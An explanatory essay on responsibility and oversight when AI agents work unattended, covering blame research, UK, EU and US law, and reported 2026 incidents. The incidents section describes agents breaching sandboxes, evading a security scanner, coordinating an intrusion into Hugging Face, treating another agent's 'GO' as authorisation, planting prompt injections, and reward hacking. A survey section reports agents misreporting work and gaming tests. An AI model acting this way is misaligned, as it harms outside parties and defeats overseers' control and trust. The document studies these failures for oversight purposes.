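People also set limits badly. A tired engineer may give the agent more authority than it can handle so that she can sleep, and an employer may do the same to save money. An agent with a good record might choose better limits than either of them. But it can provide most of that benefit by proposing a change and giving its reasons, as the software in the HAVEit cars did when it suggested a different level of automation. The employer can also require two people to approve any large extension of the agent's authority.

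The rule doesn't have to be the same in both directions. The agent should be free to reduce its own authority at any time, for example by declining a repair it no longer trusts itself to make. If it does so wrongly, the shop loses time and perhaps sales, but nobody loses the power to correct the mistake. However, an agent that gives up a task at three in the morning may leave nobody doing it, so it should first put the shop into a safe state.

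The hardest case is an emergency that no rule covers while nobody answers the phone. The engineer can prepare for some of these emergencies by giving the agent conditional permission, such as to undo the latest update after twenty minutes without a reply. The agent then gains authority during the night, but only because she approved it beforehand. Without such permission, the agent must stay within its limits even if it is right that exceeding them would help. The shop may lose a night's sales as a result, but that seems acceptable while nobody can reliably tell in advance which agents would be right.

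## Who is responsible when the shared work goes wrong?

An agent can stay within its limits and still do harm. Suppose the engineer lets the shop's agent release small updates overnight. At 3:10 a.m. it releases one that charges 400 customers twice, and she finds out at eight. The customers want their money back, and her employer wants to know whose fault it was. The customers are easier to satisfy, because the law mostly settles who owes them a refund.

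### Three kinds of responsibility

Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it, and morally responsible if others may fairly blame or praise them for it. They are legally responsible, or liable, if a court can punish them or make them pay damages for it.

Causal responsibility, moral responsibility and liability often occur separately. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a book chapter from Cambridge University Press, gives the example of a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, drops a glass tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but she isn't morally responsible for them as she would be if she had dropped the tube on purpose. A company can also be liable without being morally responsible, since it may have to pay for a defective product even if nobody there was careless.

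An AI can clearly have causal responsibility. The shop's agent chose the update and released it while the engineer was asleep.

The chapter argues that current AI systems can't be morally responsible, because blame and punishment only make sense if they can affect the one who receives them. Developers can retrain an agent after a mistake, but that is closer to repairing it than to punishing it. Being affected isn't enough for moral responsibility, since a dog can feel pain but nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. The chapter leaves open whether machines will ever feel anything.

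Legal responsibility doesn't require feelings. Companies have none, but people can sue them because the law treats them as persons and they own assets. An AI agent is not a legal person and owns no assets. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but the EU never adopted it. Even if a law required every agent to have its own insured fund, people would still pay the premiums.

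After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

If an AI can't be morally responsible, the blame must fall on a person or on nobody. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that for some harms it falls on nobody.

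His argument starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine hands control to the operator through the manual, which explains how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible for the results unless the machine behaves differently, in which case the manufacturer is. For example, someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

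A machine that learns while in use breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, and neither could the building's managers. The mistake isn't a defect, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

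Unlike the lift, most language-model agents don't retrain themselves while they work. But their developers can't predict everything they will do either, and Matthias's argument depends mainly on that unpredictability.

One reply is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. The shop's owner couldn't have known that this update would fail tonight, but could have known that an unattended agent would release a bad update sooner or later. We often blame people for taking such risks carelessly. Matthias partly accepts this, since he allows that the manufacturer of the lift might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

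When everyone took reasonable care, it may sometimes be right to say that nobody is to blame. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. The Cambridge chapter argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem.

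The chapter also separates the responsibility gap from the "problem of many hands". When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design had several faults. Many people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how responsible each of them was. Since many companies and people contribute to an AI agent, some apparent responsibility gaps are probably examples of the same problem.

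These replies make the gap much narrower than Matthias claimed, but they do so by moving responsibility from the harmful action to earlier decisions, such as the decision to run the agent unattended. Having a human expert check every action would make responsibility easier to assign, but Matthias points out that this would defeat the purpose of machines built for places where no expert is available. It would also defeat the purpose of having the agent work overnight, so the engineer can be responsible for what it does at three only because of what she did before she went to bed.

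### Can someone who was absent have had control?

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a kind of control that doesn't require anyone to be present. It sets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Tracing requires that people can connect the outcome to at least one human who helped design or use the system. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it might have, and that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

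Tracing builds on the familiar idea that a drunk driver who hits someone is responsible even if he had little control at that moment, because he had control when he decided to drink before driving.

Tracking doesn't depend on whether the engineer is awake. She wants the shop to stay open so that customers can buy things without trouble. If customers are being charged twice, an agent that closes the checkout responds to that reason even while she sleeps. An agent that keeps it open because her instructions mention uptime doesn't respond to her reason, and her watching wouldn't change that. The condition is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. The employer may care more about sales and the customers more about refunds, and tracking alone doesn't determine whose reasons should prevail.

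Tracing is more demanding because the necessary knowledge may be split among several people, so that none of them meets the condition alone. The model's developer knows how it behaves in tests but has never seen the shop. The engineer knows the payment system but may not know when the model becomes overconfident. The manager who bought the agent may accept responsibility for it without understanding either the model or the payment system.

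The employer can fix this by choosing one person, giving them training and test results, and letting them refuse to run the agent overnight. If that person is the engineer, she is still connected to the outcome even though she is absent at three in the morning. But if a manager widens the agent's limits against her advice, the manager should become responsible for the result.

*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) proposes a similar idea as an engineering requirement, that an inquiry must be able to trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role in the organisation that supplies or uses the system. Each part of the system has an "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without permission from the part or person above it. A part with no safe action available switches to a fail-safe mode and informs the rest of the system.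 In the shop, every limit would carry the name of the person who set it.

This would make an inquiry much easier, but a name in a log isn't enough for tracing. The person named may have approved a limit without understanding it, or without a real chance to refuse.

### Why the nearest person gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

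In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish examined several accidents, including the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. She found that public accounts concentrated on the operators' errors, although control was spread across designers, managers and machines. The operators were the most visible people involved, but they had limited control over how the failure developed. Her few chosen cases show that blame can fall this way, but not how often it does.

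A later accident shows the pattern. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car and had been looking at her phone. American investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber for, among other things, supervising its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

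Vasquez could have put down the phone, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had asked her to watch a machine for hours while it rarely needed help, a task people do badly. Under the earlier consistency rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability, her share of the blame should depend on how well an ordinary conscientious person could have done that job. Uber's share should reflect its power to change the job.

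The engineer is away from the agent at three in the morning, but the company's records still tie her to it more closely than anyone else, because her name is on its limits and on the on-call list. She needs a written agreement on what she must do before bed and how quickly she must respond to a call. Without one, her employer may later decide that she should have foreseen whatever went wrong.

### How much did the person contribute?

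Whether blame is misplaced depends partly on how much difference the person actually made. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. When a machine recommends an action and a human decides, the human's causal share is

H(X | Y) / H(X)

Y is the machine's recommendation and X is the human's decision. The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain an observer is about the decision beforehand, and H(X | Y) measures the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the recommendation. The share is 0 if the observer can always predict the decision from the recommendation, and 1 if the recommendation doesn't help predict it.

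Suppose the agent reviews updates in the afternoon and recommends releasing half of them and blocking the other half. The engineer makes every final decision, and follows each kind of recommendation 98% of the time. Without the recommendation, her decision is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(X) is 1 bit. With it, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

Her share is therefore about 14%, although she formally decides everything.

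| How often she follows the agent | Her causal share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 98% | 14% |
| 100% | 0% |

In Douer and Meyer's calculations for a weapon system, the human's share of the responsibility fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects and both had the same priorities. The result was the same whether the weapon needed the human's approval to fire or fired unless the human stopped it, because the model ignores the time available for the decision. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that the human has much influence.

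The measure has serious limits as a guide to blame. An engineer who overrides 2% of the recommendations at random gets the same score as one who overrides exactly the 2% that are wrong. An engineer who checks every update carefully and always agrees with the agent scores zero. A low score therefore doesn't excuse someone who had a duty to catch a fault and could have caught it.

The model also treats the design of the system as fixed. While the agent works alone at night, the engineer's share of its decisions is zero, even if the limits she set that evening caused the problem. To measure her contribution, someone would have to compare the night's results under those limits with the results under different ones.

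Douer and Meyer tested the model in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Sixty people sorted items into intact and defective with help from a classifier. Their own information about the items was either weak or good. Each person worked with two classifiers, one that recognised 69% of defective items and one that recognised 87%. The model's predicted share of responsibility is the share a person would have if they made the best possible use of their own information and the classifier's.

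| Participant's own information | Classifier | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

When the classifier was accurate, people with weak information contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better by copying the classifier. Raising the human's causal share is therefore a bad goal in itself. An employer who tells the engineer that she is fully responsible for the agent's decisions may encourage her to overrule good ones.

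The participants were fairly good at judging their own influence, and said they contributed less when the classifier was accurate. But they tended to agree that a person using the accurate classifier was still responsible for the result. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement averaged between 4 and 5, compared with almost 6 for the less accurate classifier. They seem to have distinguished between influencing a result and being responsible for it.

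### How people divide the blame

To find out how people judge accidents when a human and a machine share control, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described fatal crashes to Americans recruited online. Their paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, is an early version of one published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020.

Each car had a main driver and a secondary driver, whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories the main driver was on a safe course, but the secondary driver steered into a pedestrian. In others the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. Awad and colleagues averaged the two ratings.

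When only the secondary driver made a mistake, people judged humans and machines alike. In the first study, with 786 participants, a machine that wrongly took over from a human received 84 points, and a human who wrongly took over from a machine received 87. The results were different when both drivers made a mistake:

| Main driver | Secondary driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of secondary driver |
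|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The machine's rating was 10 to 15 points lower when it shared the car with a human than when both drivers were machines. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with manufacturers, and that manufacturers will then have less reason to make their cars safer. They suggest that regulators may need to set safety standards instead of leaving this to the courts.

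A second study, with 779 participants, included a car that drove itself entirely. When it failed to avoid a pedestrian, participants gave 76 points to the car or its manufacturer and 33 to the human inside, who had no part in the driving. When a human driver made the same mistake in an ordinary car, the car or its manufacturer received 36. The 33 points could mean that people hold someone partly responsible just for using the machine, but given the similar score for the ordinary car, participants may only have been reluctant to give anyone a zero.

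The preference for blaming humans didn't appear in every kind of accident. When the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five, people rated humans and machines about equally.

Newer experiments cover AI agents. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI or a human who stole money by hacking into bank accounts. The stories differed in who chose the goal and who chose the method. These are the average blame ratings, again out of 100:

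| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The human tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method, and hacks | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the human to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells the human to make money, and the human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

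Both sets of experiments fit a simple pattern. People mostly blame whichever party does something wrong, and if both do, they blame the human more. In the fourth story, where both behaved badly, the human received 30 points more blame even though the AI gave the order. So if an engineer works through an agent's task list every morning and carries out a harmful instruction that she should have questioned, people may put most of the blame on her.

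The night shift is closer to the second story, in which the human sets a harmless goal and the AI picks the method. People blamed the AI more than the user, but they still gave the user 50 points of blame for asking it to make money.

Blame also depends on who else is involved. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either ignored the results of a security test or not run one. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the theft. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, but their ratings of the user fell, especially when the AI had chosen to hack. The fall is more surprising because the user in that version had also left the AI unsupervised.

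The user's blame fell from 50 to 28 when the story merely divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less. An internal inquiry will therefore probably blame an engineer more if it mentions only "the engineer and the AI" than if it also names the developer, the manager and the payment provider.

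These were short fictional stories about crime, and people may react differently to an overnight software fault. Awad and colleagues also point out that someone who blames a machine may really mean the company that made it. But people tend to blame the human when human and machine are both at fault, which is a good reason not to rely on instinct after an accident.

### The United Kingdom: no control, no prosecution

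The law can settle some of these questions in advance. The English and Scottish Law Commissions reviewed automated vehicles for their governments and concluded that levels of automation have no legal meaning. According to *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, their final report distinguished only between vehicles that drive themselves and vehicles that don't. The Commissions held that the organisations that supply and maintain the driving system should be responsible for how a vehicle drives itself, and that the driver should be responsible otherwise.

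The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopts this approach for Great Britain. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as having insurance. Under a 2018 law, people injured by a self-driving car can claim from its insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The government says it aims to bring the whole 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

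This fits the consistency rule well while the car drives itself, because a person who has no control over the driving has no criminal responsibility for it. It fits less well at the handover, when the car signals the user-in-charge to take over and their immunity ends after a set time. People regain their understanding of the road gradually, so if the regulator allows too little time, the user-in-charge will be responsible for driving that they aren't yet able to do.

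The shop's owner could copy the rule. The engineer would not be responsible for the agent's repairs until it had called her and given her fifteen minutes to understand the problem. Like the user-in-charge, she would keep her other duties.

### The European Union: a duty to make oversight work

The UK's rule reduces the person's responsibility to match what they can do, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act tries to increase what they can do. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unusual behaviour, stay aware of their own tendency to trust the system too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

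These duties don't apply yet. An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The high-risk list includes systems that monitor workers' performance or allocate tasks based on their behaviour, but not systems that run online shops. If the agent records how carefully the engineer reviews changes and uses this to decide which jobs to give her, it may count as high-risk, and managing her could then create more legal duties than running the shop.

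As written, Article 14 respects the consistency rule, because it requires organisations to give overseers ability and authority as well as a duty. It is less clear how the article applies to an overseer who is asleep. The Act requires oversight that suits the risk and the system's autonomy, but doesn't explicitly require someone to watch at every moment. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) say in *Humanwashing* that the legal meaning of human oversight is still unclear. Running a high-risk agent for nine hours with nobody able to stop it would be hard to reconcile with the article's purpose.

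Wilson and colleagues also warn of "humanwashing", in which companies mention a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without explaining what the human does. The EU's data protection law may encourage this, because some of its protections apply only to decisions made "solely" by automated means. A company could try to avoid those protections by adding a person who approves everything. That person would be formally responsible for decisions they had almost no part in causing. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

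### Florida: dividing the fault after a crash

American courts often divide fault into percentages after an accident. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

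In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total. McGee had already settled with the victims. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. It said it would appeal, and asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The judge refused in February 2026.

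The verdict fits the consistency rule reasonably well, though the rule can't determine the exact percentages. McGee had the authority and ability to watch the road until he chose to look for his phone. Tesla had the authority and ability to decide where drivers could use Autopilot and how the car checked their attention. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let people use the system on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

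The jury assigned twice as much fault to the human as to the manufacturer, which is the direction you would expect from Awad and colleagues' experiments. They had feared that manufacturers would escape blame, but the jury still held this one partly at fault. The verdict of one jury that heard weeks of evidence is little guide to what other juries will do.

### What is settled for AI agents

The law in late 2026 is fairly clear about what a business that uses AI agents owes its own customers. A business generally can't avoid its obligations by saying that software made the decision, an argument that failed for Air Canada. Nearly every American state has a law under which software can form a contract without a human reviewing it. Since January 2026, California has also barred people who develop, modify or use an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can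 still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. The 400 customers can therefore claim their money from the shop, even if no one there was awake.

This follows the consistency rule by putting the loss on the party that decided to use the agent and had the authority to limit it. It fits the rule less well if the shop is a small business that can't inspect the model or negotiate with its developer, because the shop can then decide whether to use the agent but has little ability to judge the risk.

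The law is much less settled on how the shop and the developer should divide the loss. Their contract usually decides it, and developers often use their standard terms to limit what they owe. If the shop claims that the developer was negligent, a court has to decide what reasonable care means for an agent that works alone, and there is no established standard for this yet. In 2024, an American court let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed against Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants. The court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent in the legal sense, but it did not decide whether Workday had done anything wrong.

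The EU is about to make it easier to claim compensation from developers for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses such as a double charge.

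The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault caused an AI system to do harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Wilson and colleagues report that citizens' groups had already criticised it for protecting companies' secrets and leaving victims with too much to prove. Someone harmed by an agent will often need its logs to show what happened, and the company they are suing may be the only one that has them.

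None of this protects the engineer much. Employers are usually liable to outsiders for their employees' mistakes at work, so the customers are unlikely to sue her. But her employer can discipline or dismiss her, subject to employment law, for a failure she had no power to prevent. The agreement about her duties, and a record of what she knew and when the agent called, may protect her more than any of the rules about AI.

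## What has gone wrong when AI agents worked without a human in the loop?

The most detailed accounts of unattended AI agents going wrong date from 2026, when OpenAI and the British government each investigated incidents with agents they were running. Most of these incidents happened in tests with some safeguards switched off, so they are better evidence of how such failures develop than of how often they happen in ordinary use.

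### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave its staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods.

One of the model's tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found an improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's rules, which ask entrants to publish their results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one searched for an hour and found a weakness.

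OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by an Anthropic model.

On another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and tried again. It openly told the user that it was avoiding the scanner. Even if the shop's agent were just as open in its log, the engineer would not find out until eight.

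OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time is not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It paused access to the model and trained it to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the work and alert the user.

When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. One missed action was a command to kill every program the model had permission to kill, which failed only because it timed out. The same command would be serious on the shop's servers. OpenAI later restored limited access, and in July it said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

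### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden text as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities.

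According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. They coordinated the attack on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

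The trouble began with 198 of the 898 tasks, which no model had ever solved and some of which were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out the hidden texts without doing the hacking. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's scoring program would check how they had got the answer. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

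OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents, which starts the first message board |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and sees forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the service that hosts the board offline after agents overload it |
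| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems leads the company to start stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

The people leading the response on 5 July didn't realise how significant the message board was, although other staff had seen it weeks earlier. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, a week before OpenAI learned that the agents were its own. People at OpenAI had seen the warning signs, but these either didn't reach the right colleagues or didn't seem serious enough to stop a test.

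These dates come from OpenAI's own investigation, which METR did not check, but they are fairly believable because they embarrass the company. METR's figures rely on AI agents that the researchers describe as often unreliable. The agents did much of the analysis because there was so much material.

### A health portal and a government test

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government in September. If an incident isn't discovered for about two months, an organisation could delete the logs it would need to investigate.

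The British case came to light much faster. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking challenges 122 times with several models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July, according to AISI's technical paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2026)).

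Scientific American reports that 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents sent people malicious files, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, and left behind accounts that later agents could use. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything.

AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. In the case that worried it most, an agent tried to get code accepted into a software project. AISI was fortunate that the project's human maintainer, who had no part in the test, checked the code and rejected it.

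### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

In AISI's test, seven models attempted hacking challenges with their safety filters off, and 8% of the runs included unsanctioned action. That rate is very weak evidence of how often an agent that restarts servers would fail. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that adding the instructions and software that customers' agents use could reduce its models' tendency to attack other systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that test results can greatly overstate the risk in ordinary use.

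Lists of incidents are even harder to interpret, because the failure rate depends on the total number of runs. METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against their users' wishes, escaped from a test or invented results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The failure rate would be 4.4% if those cases came from a thousand runs, but 0.0044% if they came from a million.

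The list also leaves out every incident that nobody noticed. Suppose two developers have the same number of agent runs. One reviews all its runs and reports ten incidents, while the other reviews a tenth of its runs and reports two. The second developer looks safer, but it probably had about twice as many incidents. A rise in reports could mean that agents are getting worse or that developers are watching them more closely.

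### Everyday failures

Most people who delegate to an agent have more ordinary problems than an attack on another company. To classify them, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight communities on Reddit, a discussion site. The posts date from January 2025 to June 2026 and are mostly about programming. A language model picked out 4,367 posts that described an agent carrying out a task in a way its user didn't expect. These contained 6,623 separate failures, which Mittal and colleagues sorted into 23 categories and seven groups:

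| Group | Typical failure | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | Running on without progress, or costing too much | 29.0% |
| Following instructions and plans | Ignoring an instruction or departing from an agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reporting work that the agent did not do | 17.3% |
| Limits of autonomy | Working outside the task, or not asking before a serious step | 15.7% |
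| Social behaviour | Sounding too certain, or flattering the user | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Revealing private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passing a test without solving the problem | 1.9% |

The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. Users complained over three times as often about agents that took a serious step without asking (4.2%) as about agents that asked too often (1.2%). This doesn't prove that agents ask too rarely, because few people would write a post about one unnecessary question.

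The shares also don't measure how often agents fail, because people post about what annoys or surprises them, and the classifier missed about a third of the failures in a sample that Mittal and colleagues checked by hand. They therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. Of the people asked, 15 of 17 had seen an agent give in to the user against the evidence, and 11 of 17 had seen one keep running without making progress. Only 5 of 17 had seen an agent get around a security control, and 1 of 14 had seen one expose private information.

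The survey's ranking of categories had almost no relation to Reddit's, which is good evidence that complaints don't measure how often failures happen. The survey doesn't measure failures per task either, since someone who has seen a failure once in a thousand tasks gives the same answer as someone who sees it daily.

More troubling for the night shift, people expected the failures they rated as most serious to be the hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61). These included getting round security controls and reporting work that the agent had not done. An engineer who reads the log at eight will easily see that the agent spent four hours on one repair, but she is much less likely to see that it switched off a security check at two and reported that everything was normal.

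People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious, and were more willing to keep delegating, than people who had only imagined it. Those who had experienced it may have learned to deal with it. But the survey recruited people who use agents often, so it would have missed anyone who stopped using them because of a bad experience.

### Unclear limits and impossible goals

The NanoGPT model had conflicting instructions from OpenAI and the contest. A person would probably have assumed their employer's instruction came first. The shop's agent could make the same mistake if the engineer tells it to keep incident details private but the payment provider tells merchants in its guide to report faults on a public forum. She can prevent this by adding one sentence in the evening that states whose instructions take priority.

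Even clear limits may stop working during a long job. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions as their runs got longer. An agent that respects the engineer's limits at midnight may therefore have lost track of them by 5 a.m., so it is safer to enforce the limits with separate software than to rely on the agent's memory.

Impossible goals can also lead agents to cheat. In the Hugging Face incident, agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had worked for longer. Training had probably encouraged this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating had become more common during training that contributed to the model behind most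 of the attack.

The shop can set an impossible goal by accident. If the payment provider's servers are down, the agent can't restore payments, but an instruction to "keep the checkout working" gives it no reason to stop trying. A better instruction would let it close the checkout and leave a note after two failed repairs. OpenAI is now training its models to do something similar by rewarding them for recognising a broken task and then asking for clarification or stopping.

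### Errors that spread between agents

Agents often pass work to other agents, and each handover can introduce a mistake. If each of n agents does its part correctly with probability s, and the mistakes are independent, the whole chain is correct with probability

sⁿ

If each agent has a 98% chance of being correct, a chain of five agents is correct 90% of the time and a chain of twenty only 67% of the time. If a check after each agent catches and corrects 80% of the mistakes, the chance that a mistake gets through falls from 2% to 0.4% per agent, and the chain of twenty is correct 92% of the time. If the check catches only 20%, the chain of twenty is correct 72% of the time. Agents built on the same model tend to miss the same mistakes, so a check by another copy of the model may be closer to the 20% case.

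At Hugging Face, one wrong belief about the scoring program spread among hundreds of agents and gave them a reason to work together. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. METR checked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined it.

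Agents also treated each other's messages as permission. One paused because it recognised that nobody had authorised it to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if it had approval. An agent that delegates a task can pass on only the authority it has. If a supplier's agent tells the shop's agent that a refund has been approved, the shop's agent should check this against the permissions that the engineer or her employer set.

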